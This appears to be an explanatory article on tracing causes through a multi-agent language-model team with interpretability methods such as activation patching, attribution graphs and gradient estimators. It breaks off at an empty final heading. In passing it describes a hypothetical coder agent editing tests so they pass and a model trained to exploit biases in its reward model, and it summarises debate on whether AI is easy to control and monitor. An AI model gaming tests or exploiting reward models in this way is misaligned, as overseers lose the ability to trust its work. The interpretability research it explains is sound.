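# Treating a multi-agent language-model system as one computational graph for mechanistic analysis

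## Language-model agents and the graph that connects them

A multi-agent language-model system is a program that repeatedly calls one or more language models, gives each call a role, and passes text between them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal parts that produce it. Most of its successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), and the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. A team of agents is also a computation, so one can draw every network run, message and tool in it as a single graph. How far the methods for tracing causes inside one network still work on that graph depends largely on what its links are made of.

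### From tokens to agents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The input, called the context, is all the text available to the model for that pass, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and whatever the model has already written of its reply. The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A small routine outside the network, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the context, and the next forward pass begins. The reply ends when the sampler draws a special end token.

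A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Close to zero, the sampler almost always takes the most probable token, while higher values spread the probability more evenly across tokens. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that models perform worse when they choose tokens deterministically, with no randomness at all.

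A 300-token reply takes about 300 forward passes, so even a single answer from one model is a chain of passes with a random draw between each pass and the next.

A language model keeps nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt and returns an answer. Anything the next call needs from the last one has to be in the new prompt. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it sends the earlier turns with each new message.

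The textbook defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness, which is the surrounding software. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, runs the tools called in an answer, stores state and determines when to call the model again. It also handles tasks that models do badly, such as tracking the pieces in a board game. When a model plays against itself, pieces may appear and vanish between moves, but a few lines of ordinary code can track them correctly.

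An agent is a language model with a role, a context and usually some tools, controlled by a program, the harness, that calls it repeatedly. Several agents can share one model. In "tree of thoughts", a method for solving puzzles, the harness prompts a model to propose next steps, prompts it again to judge them, and keeps track of the branches itself. Such arrangements are usually called self-reflection, though van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

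### A code-review team

The example from here on is a team of four agents that maintains software. A planner receives a request, say to fix a bug that logs users out too early, and breaks it into steps. A coder writes the change. A tool, an ordinary program with no language model in it, runs the software's tests and returns the results. A reviewer reads the change and the test results and sends either "approve" or "reject", with a reason. A coordinator reads the verdict and decides whether to merge the change into the main code. After a rejection, the coder tries again. All four agents can read and write a shared notes file.

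Suppose the team merges a change that removes a security check. The reviewer's network may have failed to detect the deletion, or it may have detected it but discounted it because the planner had written in the notes file that the check had moved elsewhere. The coder may have edited the tests so that they passed. Or the reviewer's network may have given "reject" a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%, and the sampler happened to draw "approve". Each explanation places the fault in a different part of the system, but the bad merge looks the same in every case.

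Companies use systems of this general shape. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. About two in ten respondents overall were scaling coding agents. The survey covered agents in general, so the share running them in teams is presumably smaller.

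Firms seem less sure about the merge decision. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents that let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but even in August many organisations left decisions like the coordinator's to software or planned to.

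### Graphs and causal models

A computational graph breaks a calculation into nodes, each of which computes a value, and arrows that show which values each node uses. A neural network's forward pass is such a graph, with an enormous number of arithmetic steps. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) includes randomness by defining a graph with three types of node. Input nodes take their values from outside the graph. Deterministic nodes are fixed functions of the nodes that feed them. Stochastic nodes are random draws whose probabilities depend on the nodes that feed them. An ordinary neural network is the special case with no stochastic nodes. When a language model writes text, each token it generates is a stochastic node.

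A graph of this kind shows what depends on what. A structural causal model also specifies what would happen if some part were different. It consists of variables, a function for each variable that computes it from others, and noise terms for whatever the model treats as random. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves every other function unchanged.

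Chatzi and colleagues put the writing of a single reply into this form. In slightly simplified notation, if Sᵢ₋₁ is the text so far, including the prompt, the next step is:

Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁)  
Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)  
Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Here f is the network, Dᵢ the probabilities it computes, g the sampler, Uᵢ the noise and Tᵢ the new token. Once the noise is fixed, the same text always gives the same token.

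In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To isolate the effect of writing "purple" instead, one has to replace the word and generate the rest with the original sampling noise. The continuation is then that purple is the colour of lavender. If the sampler draws fresh noise, the continuation is instead a thank-you for asking and the same question in return. That change may have nothing to do with purple, because fresh noise also changes the ending when "blue" is left in place.

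*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between interventions, which show what tends to happen after a change, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular run. Someone who wants to improve the team would ask what tends to happen, while someone investigating the bad merge would ask about that run.

Many different samplers and noise distributions produce the same token probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes for a given run, so the probabilities alone cannot determine what would have happened. Chatzi and colleagues choose a sampler that adds an independent random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and takes the token with the highest total. If this sampler drew token A when A and B had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would still draw A with the same random numbers if a change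 moved the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. This choice of sampler is a sensible convention, but any claim about what the reviewer "would have said" depends on it.

### One run at three resolutions

The system graph of the code-review team can be coarse or fine. At the coarsest resolution, the nodes are calls, tools and states of the notes file, and the edges are what passes between them. *From Agents to Edges* (2026) gives a compact version for teams without loops. Each agent receives the messages of its immediate predecessors, joined in a fixed order, as its context from the other agents. Its output is a random draw that depends on this context, its instructions and its own information about the task. This description leaves out what happens inside the model.

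*Maestro* (2025) adds an adapter to each edge and a rule to each node for merging several inputs. An adapter is code that reformats one agent's output before it becomes another's input, and it can remove information that the first agent's language model included. If the harness in the example trims the reviewer's message to its first word, the coordinator gets "approve" without the three reservations that followed. *Maestro* also unrolls loops over time, so the coder's first and second attempts become separate nodes.

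A design and a run also have different graphs. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reusable template, the realised graph of a particular run, and the execution trace (here called the execution log), which records the run's states, actions, observations and costs. The agent team's template allows for revision after a rejection, but a given run may contain one revision or none. An intervention can therefore change the graph, which can't happen inside a single forward pass, where the wiring is fixed. If an experimenter changes the reviewer's "approve" to "reject", the coder has to run again, and the graph gains nodes that the original run didn't have.

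At the middle resolution, each call becomes a chain of tokens, and the reviewer's verdict is one node with a probability attached. That probability distinguishes a verdict the model would give 99 times in 100 from one it would give 51 times in 100, whereas the two look identical at the level of calls.

At the finest resolution, each forward pass consists of activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on its way from context to probabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually work at this level. They look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that represent some recognisable property, and for circuits, which are connected parts that together produce a behaviour. The graph is very large at this resolution, since ten calls of 500 tokens each make 5,000 forward passes, each with its own activations at every layer. The test runner has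 no activations, so it has to be explained as an ordinary program.

### What changes between one agent and the next

A single reply is already a chain of forward passes. Adding a second agent does more than lengthen that chain, because the links between agents differ from the links within a reply in what they carry. Within one reply, the text so far and the model's weights are enough to recompute every earlier activation. Later forward passes also use those activations directly through attention, the part of the network that takes in vectors computed at earlier positions in the text. An early activation can therefore affect a later word both through the tokens that the sampler drew and through attention, which bypasses the sampler.

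When the coder's message reaches the reviewer, the reviewer's model cannot attend to the coder's activations. It computes new activations from the message in its own context, which does not include the coder's instructions or abandoned drafts. "Done as agreed" may have had a precise meaning in the coder's context but mean almost nothing in the reviewer's. Schulman and colleagues say that one node deterministically influences another if some path between them contains only deterministic nodes. Within a reply, such paths run from early activations to late ones. There are no such paths between two agents that exchange sampled text, and gradient-based methods also run into difficulty there.

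The weights may also change between roles. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of agents, separates logical roles from physical models, so the planner and the reviewer might be one network with two prompts, two separate networks, or two networks that share some of their parameters. This makes a large difference for interpretability because, if both roles run on the same weights, a feature found in the planner's activations lies in the same direction in the reviewer's, even if it is used differently in the two contexts. Two separately trained networks do not share these directions. If a company sells access only to one network's text output, outsiders cannot examine that network's activations.

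### Access to the internals

The question has some bearing on a dispute about AI risk. In September 2023, Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that AI systems are easier to control than people or animals because they are "white boxes". Developers have full read and write access to a neural network, whereas nobody can observe or edit most of what happens in a brain. Training uses that access through backpropagation, an algorithm that computes how to adjust each weight to improve performance. On this view, a hidden murderous plan would be exposed to the training process, which would tend to remove it because it wouldn't improve the score. Later that year, in "AI is easy to control", Belrose and Quintin Pope again cited white-box access as part of their case and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

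Nate Soares objected, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, that having a network's weights is a long way from understanding what goes on in it. Pope replied that the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability and concerned only how much better one can control a system by optimising it from the inside. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, suggested dropping the word "box" and keeping two facts that both sides could accept: anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, and satisfactorily explaining why it wrote "apple" and not "banana" might still take decades of work.

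Neither dispute was about teams, and both readings of "white box" are harder to apply to a team. Full access to four networks is not enough to locate the cause of a bad merge, which may be a line in the notes file or a trimmed message. Developers can optimise a whole team by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the outcome, not an unbroken chain of derivatives. But much of a team's behaviour depends on prompts and harness code, which have no weights to adjust. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose wrote that the argument assumes white-box optimisation, but that even with prompt engineering alone people would be better placed than they are with other humans, because they can run many controlled experiments. The point about experiments applies rather well to teams, since one can reset a team, edit a message and run it again.

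In the same discussion, the researcher Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is a real advantage, but worried about very capable systems leaving the laboratory and interacting with other AI systems in ways that are hard to monitor. Some evidence suggests that tests of single models miss part of what happens in groups. In simulated games with large populations of agents, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that a model can rank highly on standard evaluations and still produce strategies that undermine cooperation. That setting is very different from four agents and a test runner, and the study measured behaviour without looking inside the models. It leaves open whether someone with access to every agent's activations could have predicted the problem.

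## How attribution works inside one forward pass

Someone with full access to the reviewer's network can record every activation in the forward pass that produces a verdict, but the recording alone doesn't show which activations affected the verdict. The most direct way to find out is to change some of them and run the rest of the forward pass. Most methods for tracing causes inside a network either do this or estimate the effect of doing it.

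### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the reviewer's prompt shows a code change with a minus sign in front of a security check, which marks the line as deleted, and the network favours "reject". This is the clean run. For the corrupted run, the experimenter changes the minus to a plus, which marks the line as added, and the network favours "approve". The experimenter records the activations in both runs, then repeats the clean run but replaces one component's activations with those from the corrupted run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

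The effect is the change in some chosen measure of the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define the effect of a component S on an input x as:

effect of S = M(x) − M(x, with S swapped)

M is often the difference between two logits, the scores a network gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. If the logit of "reject" exceeds that of "approve" by 3 in the clean run and by 1 after the swap, the component's effect is 2.

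The meaning of this number depends on the corrupted prompt. Parts of the network that respond to the text being code, or to a verdict being due, have nearly the same activations in both runs, so they score close to zero even though the verdict depends on them. Researchers sometimes substitute zeros or a component's average activation instead. This tests whether the verdict depends on the component in general, but it can put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

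Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection, changing what one component passes to one other component and leaving the rest of its output alone. An algorithm called ACDC automates this by working backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and deleting those whose effect falls below a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. In early work of this kind, the nodes were whole attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and researchers then had to work out what each head did. One example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 for identifying which of two named people receives an object.

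### Estimating the swaps with gradients

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every connection it tests, which becomes expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

Here h is the vector of activations that the experimenter would have swapped. The gradient ∂M/∂h measures how fast M changes as each number in h changes slightly. Two forward passes produce the two values of h, and one backward pass, which uses the same algorithm as training, computes the gradients for every component. The method therefore takes three passes, however many connections there are.

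The formula assumes that M changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one. Suppose M = min(h, 1), so that evidence beyond a certain strength makes no further difference, and h is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Swapping in the corrupted value would lower M from 1 to 0. But the gradient at h = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Here the average gradient between 0 and 3 is one third, and multiplying it by the change of 3 in h gives the correct drop of 1.

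Even real swaps can miss redundant components. If either of two components can detect the deleted line on its own, swapping only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are simultaneously small, necessary and sufficient for it.

Researchers also developed most of these methods on datasets of near-identical prompts, where they could average the scores to remove noise, but a bad merge happens once, on one prompt. The survey describes a recent extension of EAP-IG that finds circuits for individual queries in ordinary language, which is closer to what someone investigating the merge would need.

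### Features in place of neurons

A circuit made of attention heads and neurons is hard to read because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. One suspected reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to a running vector for that position, the residual stream. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input:

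z = σ(W_in h_in)  
h_out ≈ W_out z

The entries of z are the features. They far outnumber the neurons, but only a few are active at any position, because training penalises activity and the function σ sets weak responses to zero. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the explanations. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph left out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn in the longer one. If the original model works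 that way too, the shorter explanation is less accurate, though easier to read.

### The replacement model and its graph

Replacing every MLP with transcoder features produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly demanding test because the researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement model that predicts a different token on half of these prompts can't explain the original on its own.

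Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy two things from the original run and hold them fixed: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the factors that the network uses to rescale its activations. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The resulting model reproduces the original activations and outputs exactly on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

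Freezing these parts makes the direct interactions between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has strength 0.5, the edge contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. The contributions from all incoming edges add up to the Texas feature's total input, and a threshold then determines whether the feature becomes active.

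The resulting attribution graph runs from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to the logits of possible next tokens. It also contains error nodes, one for each difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward from a logit ends if it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, A² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is then:

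B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers prune the graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and severe pruning left 27. The pruned graph is still too large to take in at once, so researchers sort similar features by hand into groups called supernodes.

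### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

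In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" fed a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming group both fed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in the original model by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

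They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, a form of interchange intervention. The model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence in this example for the two-step account, because that account predicts "Sacramento" and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin does not.

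The suppression experiments are weaker evidence than they appear to be. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass the test, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only indirect effects have a realistic chance of failing. In the methods paper, the researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they had to push them to negative values. This was probably because the features they had found carried only part of the mechanism.

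### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is a success, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are selective. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases show only a small part of what the model does.

Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, are one reason an attribution graph only partly explains a forward pass. The average reconstruction error was 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, which had 30 million features, and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. When the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered. However, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, and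 the other 39% began at error nodes. The gap can be much larger on unusual text. When researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the edges predict effects in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, which is good enough for choosing which experiments to run. When they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

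Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes explain what a model did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, an investigator has to find out why the declining features were off. Similarly, if a reviewer in the code-review team overlooks a deleted security check, the important fact may be that no feature for the deletion became active. The investigator would have to compare that run with one in which the feature did become active, and would need a fairly good guess about which feature to look for.

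### Why attention goes where it does

The frozen attention patterns are a larger limitation. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of option B but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

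A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How strongly one position attends to another depends on a score, qᵀWk, where q is the residual-stream vector at the attending position, k is the vector at the other position, and W is a fixed matrix for the attention head. Writing q and k as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus bias and error terms, and the largest terms identify the pairs that contributed most to it. In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features on 1945 attracted the attention. When the researchers weakened these features there and added them to a wrong option, the model's answer changed.

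They could not find out how the "correct answer" features arose, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. They also found redundancy among the attention heads. On the Aunt Sally prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' patterns. This suggests that later heads had been making up for the loss. Because the method uses residual-stream features instead of transcoders, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt.

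Other work replaces the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which approximates a layer's attention heads with a much larger set of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at each token. The OpenMOSS research group has combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced that anyone can generate such attribution graphs online for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and showed the Dallas example with its attention nodes included.

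One can also retrain the model to make its attention sparser. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), five attention heads accounted for 80% of the attribution after retraining, compared with more than forty before, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. The graph describes the retrained model, however, which is the wrong model for investigating a past merge unless the team was already using it.

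### Labour, cost and long inputs

Reading an attribution graph takes an expert a long time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also accepts images, but human experts still had to derive the final circuit for each prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label and group features, with useful results. The test covered 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignored each feature's layer and position in the text.

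Training transcoders also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours to train on an H100 GPU. Researchers can reuse a trained transcoder on new prompts, but a team of agents that runs on three different models needs a transcoder for each.

Context length is a more serious obstacle for agents. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, so a context of 10,000 tokens, which is modest for a coding agent, would have more than two million active features before pruning. The time needed to compute the graph is proportional to that number, though starting from the output and expanding only the most influential nodes saves much of the work. Barez and colleagues also point out that the published accuracy figures come from short texts and mostly small models. *Automated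 Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2025 project that automates part of the analysis, limits its evidence to short factual prompts and makes no claim about long chains of reasoning. All the circuits described above come from prompts of one sentence to a few lines.

Methods that work on much longer texts give less detailed answers. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (ICML 2026) presents FlashTrace, which scores each piece of an input by how much it contributed to an answer. FlashTrace follows that influence back through the model's written reasoning. It works on long documents and code, and is over 130 times faster than earlier methods. An investigator could learn from the scores that a line in the notes file mattered to the verdict, but not what the network did with it.

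Long outputs are also difficult to explain because each word needs its own attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers. Asked about law schools, it listed five and then told the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. Of 50 continuations sampled from the same point, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% urged the user to vote. The attribution graph for the first word of the change of topic contained features that promote "remember" and "by the way", along with features for both topics. Such a graph can explain why the model changed the subject, but the choice between 9-1-1 and voting was partly made in later words, which the graph doesn't cover.

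### A checklist for links between calls

These methods depend on four conditions, which usually hold within one forward pass but each have to be checked separately for a link between two calls.

- Do both ends of the link use the same weights, and can the investigator read and change the activations there? The strength of an edge comes from one network's weights, and separately trained networks do not share feature directions.
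- Is there a differentiable path from one end to the other? Attribution patching and attribution graphs both need derivatives. Activation patching does not, since it only requires that everything downstream can run again.
- Does the input stay fixed? An attribution graph describes one exact text, including any words that the model itself wrote earlier. Patching compares two texts, but they have to line up, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. If a change upstream makes the coder write a longer message, the positions in the reviewer's prompt no longer correspond.
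- Is there a single number to explain? Within a forward pass it can be the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "reject". A 300-word review has no such number until someone chooses one. Attributing each of its words directly to the prompt isn't enough either, because, as Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out, that discards the influence of the generated words on one another.

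## Attribution across sampled text

In the code-review team, the reviewer's and coordinator's networks are both differentiable, but they are connected by sampled text, which is not. Backpropagation from the merge decision can reach the words in the coordinator's prompt but cannot continue into the reviewer's network. Workarounds either need many runs or give biased results, and for many purposes it is better to stop at the message and explain each network separately.

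### Where the chain rule stops

The chain rule gives the effect of an early value on a later one by multiplying the derivatives along the path between them. Suppose the reviewer gives "approve" a probability of 0.7, and the sampler writes "approve" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. In one run the number is 0.55. If a small change inside the network lowers the probability to 0.69, the sampler still writes "approve" and nothing downstream changes, so the derivative is zero. The same is true for almost any other random number, and at the exact point where the word flips, the derivative does not exist. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero.

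Over many runs, though, the probability clearly matters. Say the coordinator merges the change with probability 0.9 after "approve" and 0.2 after "reject". If p is the probability of "approve", the overall probability of a merge is:

J = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

At p = 0.7 this is 0.69, and it changes smoothly with p. In turn, p changes smoothly with z, the logit of "approve". If the logit of "reject" stays the same, dp/dz = p(1 − p) = 0.21, so:

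dJ/dz = (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.21 = 0.147

This calculation was easy because there were only two possible messages and both merge probabilities were known. A 300-word review has far too many possible versions to sum over, so the derivative has to be estimated from a sample of runs.

### Estimating the derivative from runs

Let P(m) be the probability that the sender writes message m, and R(m) the average outcome after it. Let θ be any quantity inside the sender's network, such as a logit, a weight or an activation. Then J = Σ P(m)R(m), and:

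dJ/dθ = Σ R(m) · dP(m)/dθ

The derivative of a logarithm gives dP/dθ = P · d(log P)/dθ. Substituting this in:

dJ/dθ = Σ P(m) · R(m) · d(log P(m))/dθ

The right-hand side is now an average over messages that occur with their usual probabilities, so each run of the team gives one estimate of it. Statisticians call d(log P)/dθ the score, and they call this method the score-function estimator. Reinforcement learning researchers call it REINFORCE.

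In the example, the score is 1 − p = 0.3 when the reviewer writes "approve" and −p = −0.7 when it writes "reject". A run with "approve" gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and a run with "reject" gives 0.2 × (−0.7) = −0.14. Neither estimate is close to 0.147, and the second has the wrong sign, but their average, weighted by the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, is exactly 0.147.

Schulman and colleagues extended the estimator to graphs with any number of random and deterministic nodes. Their formula includes a score for each random node that θ reaches through deterministic steps alone, and multiplies it by the total cost of everything downstream. An activation in the reviewer's network reaches every later word of the review this way, but not the coordinator's words, because the sampled message blocks the deterministic path. The formula therefore contains no derivative of the coordinator's network,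 so the coordinator could be a closed model or an ordinary program like the test runner, provided that someone records the final outcome.

The result describes the average over sampled runs, not what would have happened in one particular run with the same sampling noise. Like any derivative, it may also be very inaccurate for large changes.

### Noise, baselines and long messages

In practice, each run ends in a merge or no merge rather than giving a merge probability, which makes the estimates noisier. With outcomes of 1 and 0, a single estimate in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and it takes roughly 300 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value.

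The investigator can reduce the variance by subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from every outcome before multiplying by the score. This doesn't change the average estimate, because the scores average to zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0). The usual baseline is the average outcome, here 0.69, which changes the two estimates from 0.27 and −0.14 to 0.063 and 0.343. Both now have the right sign, and the variance has fallen by about half.

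*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) uses a better baseline, the average outcome weighted by the square of the score. In the example, this baseline is 0.41, and both estimates become exactly 0.147. They agree exactly only because the choice is between two options. The coordinator's own randomness also remains, so yes-or-no outcomes still require about 135 runs.

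Longer messages make the problem worse. A message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score is also a sum. An activation near the start of the reviewer's call may affect 300 later tokens, each of which adds a random term with mean zero. These terms add variance even if the coordinator reads only the verdict. According to Schulman and colleagues, the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables.

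Other agents add noise too, since a run can go well or badly for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of small models on school mathematics problems, with a router choosing one agent's answer. Subtracting a suitable baseline made training faster than giving every agent the raw outcome when there were nine agents, but they found no difference with three.

More runs do not help with attribution when agents interact. Suppose a bad merge requires both a careless edit by the coder and an oversight by the reviewer. Either mistake alone produces no bad merges, but the two together produce one, so we cannot give each agent a fixed credit that adds up correctly in every case. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, such credits exist only if agents never interact. Otherwise, an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present.

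### Replacing the word with a blend

Instead of sampling many runs, an experimenter can make the link differentiable. A language model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, so the experimenter could give the coordinator 0.7 times the embedding of "approve" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "reject". This blend, often called a soft token, changes smoothly with the reviewer's probabilities, so gradients can pass through it.

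With the straight-through estimator, the coordinator still reads the sampled word "approve", but the software computes gradients as if the sampler had passed on the probabilities unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Hinton and calls it "clearly a biased estimator". The estimate has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed when it passes through more layers.

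The Gumbel-softmax adds randomness to the blend. It is a smooth version of the sampler that Chatzi and colleagues chose for their counterfactuals. Instead of taking the token with the highest total, it gives every token a weight:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the token's probability, gᵢ is the sampler's random number for that token, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the weights yᵢ define the blend. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) shows that as the temperature τ approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token sampled with exactly the original probabilities, while at high temperatures it approaches an equal mixture of all tokens. Researchers often combine the two methods, using a real token in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient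 Optimization* (2026) used this combination on simulations of random reactions, where the gradients were biased but still effective for optimisation.

The example shows the bias. Let a be the weight on "approve" in the blend, and f(a) the coordinator's probability of merging. In normal operation the coordinator receives a whole word, so only f(0) = 0.2 and f(1) = 0.9 matter. Between those endpoints f could have any shape, so suppose it is f(a) = 0.2 + 0.7(3a² − 2a³), which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The straight-through estimator uses the slope at a = 0 or a = 1, so it gives zero in every run. The blend uses the slope at a = 0.7 and gives 0.185. The correct answer is 0.147 whatever shape f has between those endpoints, and more runs would not bring either estimate closer to it.

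### How models read blended tokens

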